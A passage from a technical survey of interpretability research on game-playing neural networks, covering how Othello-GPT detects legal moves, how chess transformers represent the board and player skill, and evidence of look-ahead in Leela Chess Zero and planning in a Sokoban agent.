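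The researchers in the 2024 project looked for neurons that detect these patterns. They treated each neuron as a classifier that gives a positive result when its activation passes a threshold, and tested it on 60,000 boards. They found 610 neurons, mostly in the second half of the network, that each detected a group of patterns making the same move legal, with an F1 score above 0.99. Those in layers 4 to 6 covered 75.2% of the 1,036 patterns. Coverage rose to 90.6% when the researchers lowered the F1 cutoff to 0.9 and included neurons that serve more than one move.

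Those percentages understate the result because the total includes the 76 patterns that can never occur. If none of these is among the patterns covered, the figures rise to about 81% and 98% of the remaining 960.

Ablating a single pattern neuron in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of its move by an average of 1.5% and raised the probability of other squares by 0.03%. The effect is specific to that move, but its small size suggests that several neurons usually support the same move.

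In layer 7, by contrast, ablating a pattern neuron raised the probability of its move by an average of 15%, so these neurons suppress legal moves. The project's explanation is that random games train the network to give every legal move the same probability. A square that is legal along three lines could otherwise get a higher probability than a square that is legal along one, and the last layer may remove the difference.

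Some other neurons respond to the move number, regardless of which moves were played. The project calls them clock neurons and suggests that they encode how likely a square is to be legal at each stage of the game. Corners, for example, are never legal in the first few moves and are much more likely to be legal towards the end. This pattern holds in the data but isn't part of the rule for a legal move.

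Maar found that the neurons in layer 7, the last layer, get most of the information they use through that layer's attention heads. For the current move, Maar gave these neurons the residual stream from the end of layer 0 plus the output of the layer 7 heads, leaving out everything layers 1 to 6 had added directly. The model's top prediction was then illegal 0.061% of the time, compared with 0.007% for the intact network. The middle layers are still necessary because the layer 7 heads use their output.

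### Replacing neurons with decision trees

The researchers found the pattern neurons by searching for patterns they already had in mind. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) used a more general method in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions, to predict the neuron's activation from the true state of the game. The questions could be about what was on each square, which move had just been played and which discs it had flipped. Each prediction used at most four questions.

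In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation (R² above 0.7) for 913 of the 2,048 neurons, or 45%. Such rules fitted best in layers 5 and 6, where the network finds legal moves, and less well in the layers that build the board. The trees also did better than a weighted sum of the same facts, as one would expect if the neurons respond to combinations of squares.

To test whether the trees were adequate, Singh and colleagues replaced the well-fitted neurons with their trees, several layers at a time, except in layer 7, where the neurons did not fit simple rules. The network still predicted legal moves accurately. When they instead removed the same neurons or fixed them at their average activation, performance fell sharply, especially in layers 5 and 6. The trees therefore preserve what the rest of the network needs from these neurons.

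The second test was more specific. For each playable square, Singh and colleagues chose two patterns that make a move there legal, one on a diagonal and the other on a row or column. They ablated the neurons whose trees responded to one of them. They then compared positions where only that pattern was present with positions where only the other, the control, was present. These are the results for the 48 squares outside the middle 4×4 block:

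| Effect on the move's probability | Ablated pattern present | Control pattern present |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Fell below 10% of its original value | 34.4% of positions | 7.9% |
| Fell below 1% of its original value | 7.7% of positions | 0.8% |

The ablation did the most damage to the pattern that the trees had identified. But in about two thirds of those positions, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability, so the network must have other ways to find it. The results were weaker for the twelve squares next to the centre, perhaps because more of the neurons for those squares serve several patterns. Singh and colleagues conclude that they are missing some of the mechanisms behind the predictions.

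More than half of the neurons in layer 5 also lack a good tree. Some may follow rules that are too long for a tree with four questions. A pattern with three trapped discs already involves five squares (the empty one, the three discs and the player's own disc at the end), and 428 of the 960 patterns trap three or more discs. Longer lines are less common in real positions, so rule length may not explain many of the neurons without a good tree. Deeper trees would show how many it does explain.

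Other neurons may take part in computations spread over many neurons or heads, which a separate tree for each neuron would miss. Singh and colleagues cite Maar's work as an example, saying it identifies global flip circuits that are explicitly not rule-based. Maar's own conclusion is more modest. The evidence supports a rough account of how attention copies colours, but the attempt to explain the flips failed.

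Another experiment, by Singh and colleagues, suggests that Othello-GPT stores the board in only one linear form. They trained a probe for each square at the end of layer 5, deleted the directions it used and trained a new probe on what was left. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, no better than guessing among three labels, so the other routes to a legal move probably don't depend on a second linear copy of the board at that layer.

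### Late-game shortcuts and illegal moves

Some of those routes may not need the whole board, since late in the game the legal moves are sometimes readable before the board is. This could be an artefact of requiring all 64 squares to be correct, so Nanda and colleagues repeated the comparison requiring either 90% of the squares to be correct or only the squares that made the legal moves legal. The moves were still often readable before the board.

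Probes also read the board less accurately towards the end of the game. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network may not need an exact board because it has a shortcut, or that it may have learned the shortcut because it has trouble computing the board that late. Early in the game, the board and the legal moves sometimes both become readable in the first layer, perhaps because the network has memorised the few possible openings. In their paper on the definition of a world model, Li and colleagues give Othello-GPT as an example of a network whose world model only partly explains its behaviour, because the network also uses "a variety of brittle heuristics".

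Cao and colleagues' figure for illegal moves, 7.1% at move 58, needs some care. Their main text presents it as the probability of an illegal move at that point in the game. According to their appendix, however, the curve is cumulative. If pₜ is the total probability that the network gives to illegal moves at move t, the curve shows

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₜ),

which is the chance that a game has contained at least one illegal move by then. On that definition, the average for a single move is only about 0.1%. The curve also leaves out positions where a player has to pass. When the researchers let the network play 1,000 games by sampling from its own probabilities, 885 were legal throughout, which works out at about one illegal move in 500. The network almost always ranks a legal move first, but it leaves a little probability on illegal ones.

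An exact program would make no errors. Researchers on the 2024 project suggested that the errors might come from rare positions that the learned rules handle badly, but they had not yet checked this.

Cao and colleagues also inserted illegal moves into games and found that layer 5 activations changed less than usual from one token to the next after an illegal move. A score based on this change distinguished the illegal move from a legal one 68% of the time, and 76% of the time when the illegal move was on an empty square but trapped no discs. Such a move flips no discs, so the network may simply have less to update.

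### A bag of rules or an unrolled algorithm

The 2024 researchers concluded that Othello-GPT probably uses a bag of independent heuristics, although they could not rule out that it also uses a short algorithm. Their strongest evidence was their finding that the rule for A4 does not work when shifted to other parts of the board, whereas a general procedure would treat equivalent lines alike.

People who discussed these results replied that the comparison with an ordinary program was unfair. The obvious program replays the game, updating the board after each move. An eight-layer transformer can't do this, because a token can only use what earlier tokens have computed in earlier layers. Suppose the layers are numbered 0 to 7 and the board after move 20 is complete at the end of layer 5. The network can then compute the board after move 21 in layer 6 and after move 22 in layer 7, but it has no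 layers left for move 23. Some step-by-step processes can be computed in far fewer layers than steps, but it is not obvious that Othello's flips can be computed exactly in eight layers.

The network can therefore pass a partly computed board from one move to the next. In each layer, every token can combine the current estimates from earlier moves, apply some flips and pass on a better estimate. This fits Maar's account of attention and the gradual repair of the A4 rule's mistakes. With so few layers, rules that are only probably right may be a sensible choice.

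Another reply was that parallel computation always looks like a collection of local checks. For example, people add two binary numbers from right to left, carrying one digit at a time, but a parallel circuit can compute every carry at once. There is a carry into position i if both digits are 1 at some lower position j and at least one digit is 1 at every position between j and i. For eight-digit numbers, this gives 36 conditions. They look like a list of special cases when inspected one at a time, but together they are equivalent to the ordinary method of addition.

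A move in Othello is legal if an unbroken run of the opponent's discs, in any direction, connects the empty square to one of the player's own discs. This can happen in 960 ways, one for each possible combination of empty square, direction and run length. A network with a separate detector for each of these patterns would look like a bag of rules, even though one short rule generates them all. Rewriting that rule in terms of relative positions would not reduce the computation, since the network would still have to check it at every square and in every direction.

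In the theory of parallel circuits, the standard term for this distinction is uniformity. A circuit has a fixed size, so a task with inputs of any length needs a separate circuit for each length, and these circuits need not resemble one another. The family is uniform if one program can generate every circuit in it. Othello's rule meets this condition, because the same line would generate the 2,256 patterns for a 10×10 board. Othello-GPT has only one board size, so the equivalent test is whether a short description generates the rules the network actually has, including their mistakes.

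A short description works well for the pattern neurons in layers 4 to 6, because most of the 960 patterns have a neuron that detects them almost perfectly. This description leaves out the clock neurons, the shortcuts late in the game and which neuron detects which pattern. There is no comparable description yet for the colours of the discs. The A4 rule is not one of the 960 patterns, nor a combination of them, because it ignores who owns B4 and C4. An account of the network's rules would have to explain why the network has this rule and why it lacks the same rule elsewhere.

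Researchers could look for weights that different squares share. The opening position looks the same after a half turn or a reflection in either long diagonal, so the rule for A4 has exact counterparts for moves at D1, E8 and H5. If the network has all four rules, with similar strengths and mistakes, one description could cover them. Lee and colleagues did not study whether the rules use the board-like geometry they found in the network's record. A search like the one Chawla and colleagues used to match two versions of Othello could also test whether one transformation maps the neurons for one square onto those for another.

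The Sudoku transformer shows what a positive result might look like. Kniazev and Fijalkow found that attention heads in its middle layers each concentrate on particular rows, columns or boxes. One sentence can describe all of these heads because they apply the same operation, lowering the scores of digits already present and raising those of missing digits.

Errors in rare positions would also help decide the question. If the network learned its rules one at a time from examples, it should do worst on the patterns that were rarest in training, such as the 36 that trap six discs in a line. If something closer to a general rule produced the detectors, accuracy should depend much less on how often each pattern occurred in training. An exact algorithm that needed more layers than the network has would fail mainly in games with long chains of flips that depend on one another.

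To learn from a model's errors, researchers need to know which stage of the computation produced them. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tests chess models with move sequences designed to provoke illegal moves, and sorts the errors by type. An attempt to move a piece that isn't there clearly suggests that the model has the board wrong, but most other errors could also come from misapplying the rules. In Othello-GPT, researchers can use the linear probe to distinguish these causes. If an illegal move would be legal on the board decoded by the probe, the error probably arose while the network was computing the board. Otherwise, the fault probably lies in the neurons that detect legal moves.

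## Board state and player skill in models trained on chess transcripts

Chess is a harder test than Othello. It has six types of piece in two colours, and each type moves differently. A move is illegal if it leaves the player's own king under attack, so whether a piece may move can depend on an enemy piece at the far end of the board. The best-studied Othello network learned from random moves, but most chess models learn from games between people, who are trying to win and differ in skill.

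### Asking for the next square

In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) tested how well a model tracks the board by examining only its outputs. They trained a 12-layer transformer on up to 200,000 games in a notation that records each move as a starting square and an ending square, so a bishop's move from f1 to b5 becomes the tokens f1 and b5. If the input ends at f1, the model's next token predicts where the piece on f1 will go. A prediction of g1 suggests that the model has misidentified the piece, because bishops only move diagonally. A prediction of g2 when the player's own pawn is there suggests that it has failed to track the pawn.

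In some training runs, the researchers also put a letter for the piece type before some moves. They could then end a record with N, for knight, and check whether the model named the square of a knight that could move.

The test positions came 51 to 100 moves into games, after move sequences that never occurred in training. With 200,000 training games, the model always named a correct starting square, and it named a legal ending square 97.7% of the time. With 15,000 games, the figures were 91.3% and 74.0%. When the prompt named a piece other than the one the player actually moved next, accuracy on ending squares fell to 91.9% even with the most training data, probably because people rarely make pointless moves and the model had seen few examples of them.

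The model also relied on the early part of the game. When the researchers trained it on 50,000 games and limited its attention to the last 50 tokens, or about 25 moves, the share of predicted ending squares that were legal fell from 92.9% to 86.0%. This limit should have little effect on a network that updates a stored board after each move, so this model probably rebuilds much of the board from the full list of moves.

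These prompts test only the model's outputs, so they can't show whether it has a record of the board. A prompt such as f1 also reveals that the square holds a piece that can move.

### The board in a character-level model

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two transformers, with 8 and 16 layers, on 16 million human games from Lichess and looked for a representation of the board inside them. The models read standard chess notation, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", one character at a time. This notation usually omits a piece's starting square, so interpreting "Nf3" requires working out which knight can reach f3. The two models chose legal moves 99.6% and 99.8% of the time. All 100 games in a sample had departed from the training data by the tenth turn, so the models were not replaying stored games.

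Karvonen trained a linear probe for each square with 13 labels, one for empty and one for each of the six piece types per player. He used separate probes for White's and Black's turns in case the model shared Othello-GPT's mine/yours coding. The best probe on the 16-layer model classified 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 74.7% for the same architecture with random weights. The random network scores this well partly because many squares are empty. For bishops, which are rarer, the F1 score was above 0.99 in the trained network and below 0.5 in the random one.

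The 8-layer model's internal board state was most accurate at layer 6, while the 16-layer model's didn't reach similar accuracy until layer 12. The deeper model seems to spread the computation over the layers it has. If computing the board state took a fixed number of steps, the deeper model should have finished at about the same layer as the shallower one.

A probe of this kind has 832 directions for each player's turn, but it may be possible to describe it with fewer. In *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) trained similar probes on a 12-layer chess model. The weights for a piece such as a white knight were close to the sum of the weights from two simpler probes, one for piece type and one for colour. Describing the twelve kinds of piece on a square would then take only eight directions, six for type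 and two for colour.

### Skill as a hidden variable

The moves determine the position of the pieces exactly, but not the skill of the players. Skill is not recorded in the transcript or mentioned in the rules of chess, but it affects later moves, because a player who has just left a queen undefended is more likely than a grandmaster to blunder later in the game. Statisticians call an unrecorded influence of this kind a hidden or latent variable. A network that estimates skill from the play so far can predict human moves better.

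Karvonen trained a probe to distinguish players with an Elo rating (the standard measure of playing strength) below 1550 from those above 2050. It was right 90.5% of the time on the 16-layer model and 69.3% on a network with random weights. Predicting the exact rating gave less impressive results, with an average error of 150 points against 215 for the random network, because most players in the data had similar ratings. Karvonen did not compare the probe with a classifier that used only the moves, and the choice of opening alone might reveal a lot about skill. The comparison with the random network still shows that training made skill much easier for a probe to detect.

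Two games can reach the same position, one through careful play and the other through a series of blunders. The legal moves are the same in both, but a good predictor of human moves should give those moves different probabilities in each game, because the earlier play is evidence of the players' skill. A difference in a chess model's output between the two games is therefore a fault only if it concerns which moves are legal.

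Davis and colleagues compared their model's activations after different sequences of moves that led to the same position. These activations were more alike than activations from the data as a whole, by more than five standard deviations in the deepest layers. They conclude that the model's record of the board does not depend on which moves led to it. The comparison is lenient, though, because positions that many games reach tend to come early, and the sequences leading to them often contain the same moves in a different order. This could make the activations similar even without an exact record of the board. Pairs of positions that differ by a single piece would be a stricter control.

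### Removing a piece

Karvonen tested whether the network uses its internal board by erasing pieces from it. In each of 5,000 positions, Karvonen found the piece the model was about to move, such as a pawn on c2, and subtracted the probe's direction for "my pawn on c2" from the residual stream, leaving the transcript unchanged. The edit raised the share of the 16-layer model's moves that were legal on a board without the piece from 40.5% to 92.0%. The share was low without the edit mostly because the model still moved the missing piece.

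Only 85.4% of the edited model's moves were legal on the original board, so at least 6.6% must have been legal on the edited board alone, such as a queen's move from d3 to the vacated c2. An edit that merely discouraged moves from c2 would not explain these moves. It would still raise the share of moves legal on the edited board, because most other moves stay legal when a pawn disappears.

In a clearer example from Davis and colleagues, White opens by moving a pawn to e4 and Black replies with a pawn on d5. Their model assigned a 75.8% probability to White capturing that pawn. They then edited the model's record of four squares so that Black's pawns appeared on d7 and e5 instead of d5 and e7. On the edited board, White's e4 pawn is blocked and has nothing to capture. The model then assigned 76% to moving the d2 pawn and almost nothing to moving the e4 pawn. Because the edit did not target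 e4, the model's prediction for that pawn must depend on its record of the surrounding squares.

In a much larger test that removed single pieces, the model put 88.8% of its probability on moves that were legal on the edited board, compared with 41.0% without the edit. A random vector of the same length left the model's first choice unchanged 98.75% of the time, while the probe's vector did so only 0.05% of the time. The effect therefore depends on the vector's direction, not just its length.

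These edits are still crude. Erasing the pawn on c2 also made Karvonen's readings of the other pawns less clear. In the 8-layer model, editing only the fifth layer worked 85.5% of the time, but editing only the last worked 42.5% of the time, about the same as no edit. Davis and colleagues also tried to move their model to a later position by adding its activations from six tokens further on. Only 62.0% of the probability then went to moves legal in the later position, but they had not removed the current position, so the model may have been combining the two. The evidence is weaker still for more abstract concepts. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* describes a direction for pinned pieces in another chess transformer, but placebo tests made edits along it harder to interpret.

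### Changing the playing strength

Karvonen made a skill vector by averaging the activations over 2,000 games between strong players and subtracting the average over 2,000 games between weak ones. The model then played 5,000 games in each condition against the lowest level of the chess engine Stockfish, with draws counting as half a win.

| 16-layer model | Unedited | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
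|---|---|---|---|
| Normal starting position | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

The results after random moves are the most informative. Twenty random moves look like very bad play, and the skill probe classified 99.4% of games that began with them as low-skill. The unedited model probably played badly because it was predicting how weak players would continue. Adding the vector multiplied its win rate by 2.6, so the model already had much of the ability to play better.

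A single list of 512 numbers can therefore change the strength of play throughout a game. This is a very short description of one influence on the model's behaviour, though it leaves open how the model finds a good move. (Engines that look ahead are a separate case.)

### What sparse autoencoders recover

Probes need labels, so they can only find what researchers already have in mind. A sparse autoencoder looks for structure without labels. It is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation vector x as a sum of a few feature vectors dᵢ from a large collection:

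x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here fᵢ(x) is how strongly feature i is active, and b is a constant vector. Training penalises both errors in the sum and activity in the features, so most features are zero for any given input. Researchers hope each feature will correspond to one meaningful fact.

Board games allow researchers to check this, because they know many of the facts that the features ought to capture. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, trained more than 500 sparse autoencoders on each of two models, Othello-GPT and an 8-layer chess model. They used two scores. Coverage takes each fact, such as "there is a knight on f3", finds the single feature that detects it best, and averages the F1 scores. Reconstruction uses every feature that is at least 95% reliable when it fires, and measures how much of the board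 these features recover together. The best results were:

| Method | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, random network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe, trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The autoencoders recovered most of the board, but without a single feature for each fact. A feature that fires only for a common arrangement of pieces helps reconstruction because it is reliable evidence for each piece in the arrangement, but it does little for coverage because it misses all the other positions in which those pieces occur. A description of the board built from such features is longer than the probe's because it needs many partial detectors for each fact.

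Low coverage could also mean that the researchers' list of facts differs from the features the network uses. Some of the features they found were more general than anything on the list of pieces and squares, such as one that fired when a rook threatened a queen anywhere on the board. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, points out that even the linear probes had F1 scores below 0.95 on 6 of the 15 strategic concepts in the study, and that the autoencoders did worst on the same six. The network may not represent those six concepts well. Poor representation does not explain the low coverage of pieces, because the probes identify them almost perfectly and edits along the probes' directions change the model's moves.

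Features from autoencoders also worked poorly for editing. Edits that Davis and colleagues built from them raised the share of probability on legal moves barely above the 41.0% measured with no edit. They suggest that an autoencoder can combine unrelated facts whenever this makes its reconstructions more accurate.

In chess, researchers can check an autoencoder's features against a list of known facts, and by the coverage measure it misses about half of what it should find. The same method applied to a language model would also produce many sensible features, but without such a list, researchers couldn't tell how much it had missed. Failing to find compact structure this way is therefore weak evidence that there is none.

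### Searching for a game that breaks the rules

Test games show how often a model is right in ordinary positions. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (February 2026) instead tests whether an opponent can steer a model into an illegal move. The researchers trained 24 transformers, using six sets of games and four training methods. A model counts as sound if its top prediction is legal after every legal sequence of moves, so a single counterexample shows that it is unsound.

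The adversary plays White and the model plays Black. Each game begins with ten moves from the model's training data, and the adversary itself only makes legal moves. In one version of the attack, it tries every legal move a after the game so far, s, and adds up the probability that the model would then give to illegal replies b:

score(a) = Σ M(b | s, a), summed over all illegal b

It plays the move with the highest score, the model answers with its top prediction, and the search starts again. The main version of the attack uses only the most probable illegal reply instead of the sum. These are the results for the six models with ordinary next-token training:

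| Training games | Legal moves in test games | Games lost to an error, random opponent | Games lost to an error, search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 96.34% | 95.4% | 100% |
| 2 million random | 99.14% | 85.4% | 99.9% |
| 10 million random | 99.86% | 67.3% | 99.4% |
| 500,000 high-quality | 96.40% | 82.3% | 100% |
| 8 million by Stockfish | 99.77% | 14.9% | 64.4% |
| 16 million from Lichess | 99.85% | 10.7% | 48.1% |

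More data helped in every case. Models trained on large sets of purposeful games look much sounder than the model trained on 10 million random ones, although their accuracy on test games is about the same. This is partly because they stay in positions similar to those in their training games. When the Lichess model started from positions reached by random moves, the main version of the attack succeeded in 66.7% of games after 20 random moves and 86.4% after 60, compared with about 38% from familiar openings. A low estimate of the players' skill can't explain this, because weak players on Lichess also make only legal moves.

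Some of the errors the study counts are less serious than they sound, such as predicting that the game is over when it is not. In 70% of the Lichess games, the record stops early, usually because someone resigned, so this prediction can fairly imitate the data. But false endings also made up about half of the main attack's successes against the model trained on 10 million random games, where no one resigned. Against most of the other models, the attack succeeded mainly by forcing illegal moves.

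Many of the models suddenly became unreliable after 150 moves, the length of the longest training games. The researchers take this as a sign that the models lack an abstract record of the board. A simpler explanation is that this type of transformer learns a separate vector for each position in the sequence, and the vectors beyond the longest game were never trained. But when the researchers repeated the experiment with a different design, LLaMA, most errors came before move 150, and the main attack still beat the LLaMA model trained on Lichess games 65.9% of the time.

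### Does the decoded board matter?

If errors in a model's internal board state cause its illegal moves, then an adversary that induces those errors should cause many illegal moves. The researchers tested this with an adversary that chose whichever move made a linear probe's reading of the board least accurate. The adversary made the probe less accurate, but it often caused no more illegal moves than an opponent that moved at random.

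They also checked whether each illegal move would have been legal on the board that the probe decoded. For the ordinary Lichess model, this was true of 19% of the illegal moves in these games. The decoded board was accurate enough to rule out the other 81%.

In a further experiment, the researchers trained some models to predict both the next move and the board. On ordinary test games, the board decoded from the Lichess version was 99.99% accurate on the pieces. The search still beat this model in 41.7% of games, and only 2% of its illegal moves under the board-confusing attack fitted the decoded board.

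The researchers conclude that in most of their models the decoded board has no causal role in the prediction. Their evidence supports a narrower claim, because they probed only the last layer and any use the network makes of the board must come earlier. In Karvonen's model, as in Othello-GPT, editing a single layer worked well in the middle of the network but had almost no effect at the end. The two sets of results are compatible if the middle layers use the board to work out moves and the last layer still carries an unused copy.

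The study also measured which direction of change to the last layer would most improve the board reading, and which would most improve the move prediction. The two directions were almost at right angles. This is also expected at that point in the network, and two unrelated directions in a 768-dimensional space are nearly always close to a right angle. Testing whether the board plays a causal role in these models would require editing their middle layers, in the positions where the attack succeeds.

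### Rare errors and wrong rules

High average accuracy and frequent defeat are less contradictory than they look, because one figure is per move and the other is per game. A model that is right 99.85% of the time and makes 35 moves in a game has a 5% chance of at least one error, if errors are independent:

1 − 0.9985³⁵ ≈ 0.05

The search raised this to 48%. Most of the increase must come from leading the model into positions where it is much less reliable than average.

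Walker and Lyons (2026), in *Chess-World-Model*, found a similar weakness in the tracking of the board itself. They trained four kinds of network to output the complete state after every move, including castling rights and the move counters, so the networks did not have to infer the board from the moves without supervision. At the largest size, the networks got the entire state right for 99.95–99.99% of positions in human games, but for only 96.6–99.0% in random games of the same length. The rules were identical, so what the networks learned must depend partly on which positions people usually reach.

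Adversarial search found errors in all 24 models, so none of them applies the rules of chess exactly. These errors don't show that the models are bags of heuristics, because a short procedure that is slightly wrong would also do well on average and fail under adversarial search.

The types of error partly indicate where the procedure fails. In the adversarial games, models trained on random play failed mostly on king moves. A king may not move to any square that an enemy piece attacks, so checking one king move can involve the whole board. Models trained on large sets of purposeful games with ordinary next-token training failed mostly on pawn moves. Both groups learned from legal games under the same rules, so the difference must come from the positions and moves in their training games.

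## Planning ahead in networks trained to win at chess and Sokoban

Some game-playing networks receive the current board as input, so finding that board inside them would be weaker evidence of a world model than finding future states. A network can choose a move by reacting to features of the current position or by working out what the move would lead to. The second method requires a transition model, which is a rule for how each move changes the state.

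AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess only by playing against itself, combines a neural network with a separate search through possible continuations. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues trained linear probes on the network for human chess concepts such as king safety, mobility and forks. They could read many of these more accurately from the network's activations than from the raw board, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) extracted concepts that do not appear in human games, which four leading grandmasters then studied. McGrath and colleagues point out that their probes measure only correlation. Most of the concepts they probed also describe the current position. A network could detect a fork, for example, from the arrangement of the pieces, without computing any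 future moves.

### A future move inside Leela

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine built on AlphaZero's design. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) switched off the engine's search and studied the network that proposes moves, a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It was trained to reproduce in one pass what earlier searches had found by trying many continuations. The network has one token for each square of the board, which lets researchers change what it stores about a single square.

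The researchers started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a known best continuation. They counted each side's turn as a move, so the third move is the player's second. To avoid puzzles that simple rules could solve, they discarded any in which a small network with 390,000 parameters assigned more than 10% probability to one of the player's moves. They kept only puzzles in which Leela assigned at least 50% to each of the player's moves and the opponent's reply was easy to predict. About 22,500 puzzles remained. In one, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4.

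For each puzzle, Jenner and colleagues made one small change to the board, such as adding a pawn, that spoiled the winning move but hardly affected the small network's output. They then ran Leela on the original board, replaced its activations for one square at one layer with those from the altered board, and measured how much this lowered the log odds of the winning move, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability Leela assigns to that move.

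In layer 10, patching the square where the third move would land lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The altered square and the first move's landing square should matter in any case. Among the other 61 squares, the largest effect averaged only 0.55. In the example, Leela's choice of the knight move depends heavily on what it stores about h4.

One attention head, head 12 of layer 12, seems to carry this information back to the first move. A head has 4,096 weights, one for every pair of squares. The researchers set to zero the single weight that carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. This lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than zeroing the other 4,095 weights together.

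Other heads resemble parts of a transition model. The researchers found 22 heads whose attention follows knight moves, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the third move is a rook to h4, a rook head could compute what a rook on h4 would attack. To test this, they took the heads for the piece making the third move and blocked their attention to its landing square, except from the square it would leave. In puzzles that continued beyond the third move, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases. Blocking the same attention in the heads for other pieces had little effect.

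Finally, a probe could identify the third move's landing square. It scored each square y by comparing its activations with those of the first move's landing square t:

score(y) = (Uh_y)ᵀ(Vh_t) + c

The probe used the same matrices U and V for every square and puzzle. It was right 92% of the time after layer 12, compared with 15% on a network with random weights. The random network doesn't show how well the board alone would predict the third move, so it is not a floor in Garg's sense. The choice of puzzles makes this less of a concern, since the small network rarely favoured that move even when given the position just before it.

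### Look-ahead or stored combinations

Leela might instead recognise familiar combinations. A stored template for "knight sacrifice, recapture, rook mate" would also depend on h4, so patching that square would disrupt it too. Chess networks certainly learn tactical patterns. *Chessformer* (2026) describes fork and pin features in a related network that activate most strongly on the squares involved.

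Jenner and colleagues' filter excludes patterns that their small network could learn, but Leela is about 280 times larger and could store far more of them. The filter also favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, compared with 47% of the original set. The effects were weaker in the remaining 17%, where zeroing the single weight in head 12 had less effect than zeroing all the others.

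Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. Head 12 mattered most when the opponent recaptured on the first move's square and the player then moved elsewhere, especially if this led to checkmate. Another head in the same layer was more active in longer lines without a mate, so the heads appear to specialise in different kinds of lines.

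However, head 12 seemed to respond to the same pattern of squares whether it occurred in moves one to three or moves three to five. We would expect this from a reusable operation, but not from a template for one complete combination. Probes could also decode the fifth move and, much less accurately, the seventh.

To test whether Leela considers alternatives, Cruz selected 609 puzzles with two roughly equal lines of play. Patching the third move of one line often raised the probability of the other line's first move. This shows that a first move's score depends on its own continuation. It doesn't show that Leela compares the two lines, because if two moves share most of the probability, lowering one's probability automatically raises the other's. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, likewise report parallel reasoning in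 Leela and connect it to the design of the output stage.

Cruz concludes that these experiments can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching. The network reuses one head at different depths and the piece heads across the board, so it is unlikely to store whole combinations. But it could still be applying a few general operations only when certain patterns appear. Cruz suggests testing the network under slightly altered rules, where stored combinations should fail more often than a procedure that follows the moves.

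### Solutions that the last layers override

Even a working look-ahead mechanism may not determine the move a network plays. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move Leela would choose if its computation stopped at each layer. They found 8,648 difficult puzzles in which an intermediate layer gave the winning move but the final output did not, compared with 23,601 that Leela solved.

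The look-ahead mechanism still operated in these failures. Probes identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles, and zeroing the same weight in head 12 lowered the odds of the winning move. In 63.4% of the failures, the winning move ranked first after the last layer's attention heads, until the final MLP displaced it.

The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of these puzzles, while Leela chose a quiet move in 68.3%. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that Leela had learned to prefer safe play. They changed the activations at layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, and it then solved 71.7% of the failed puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the solve rate rose from 88.6% to 92.4%. The edit also solved about a third of the puzzles in that set that no layer had solved before, so it did more than recover answers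 the network had already found.

The training objective does not explain the failures. When the researchers ran the search that generates Leela's training targets, it put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the winning move. Someone who explained Leela's play only by look-ahead would therefore predict the wrong move in thousands of positions. An accurate account would also need to describe Leela's preference for safety and when that preference prevails.

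### Reading and editing a plan in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The agent can't pull boxes, so a single push may make a level unsolvable. The most closely studied Sokoban network uses a design that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It has no built-in model of the game and learns by reinforcement, with rewards for placing boxes and a small penalty for each step.

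The network is convolutional, meaning it updates each square from a small neighbourhood around it, using the same weights everywhere. It is also recurrent, so it keeps its activations from one step to the next. Its three layers run three times before each move. Each layer has 32 channels, each a grid of numbers laid over the board.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used linear probes to predict the direction from which the agent would next enter each square, if ever, and the direction in which it would next push a box off that square, if ever. The probes had only 160 weights and read one square's activations at a time, but they did far better than probes given the raw board. The predictions, drawn as arrows, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

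As the network computed, these routes grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and sometimes switched when a wall blocked the way. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of a level, the probes' readings predicted its later moves more accurately. Because the board had not changed during those steps, the improvement is hard to explain as an immediate reaction to the position.

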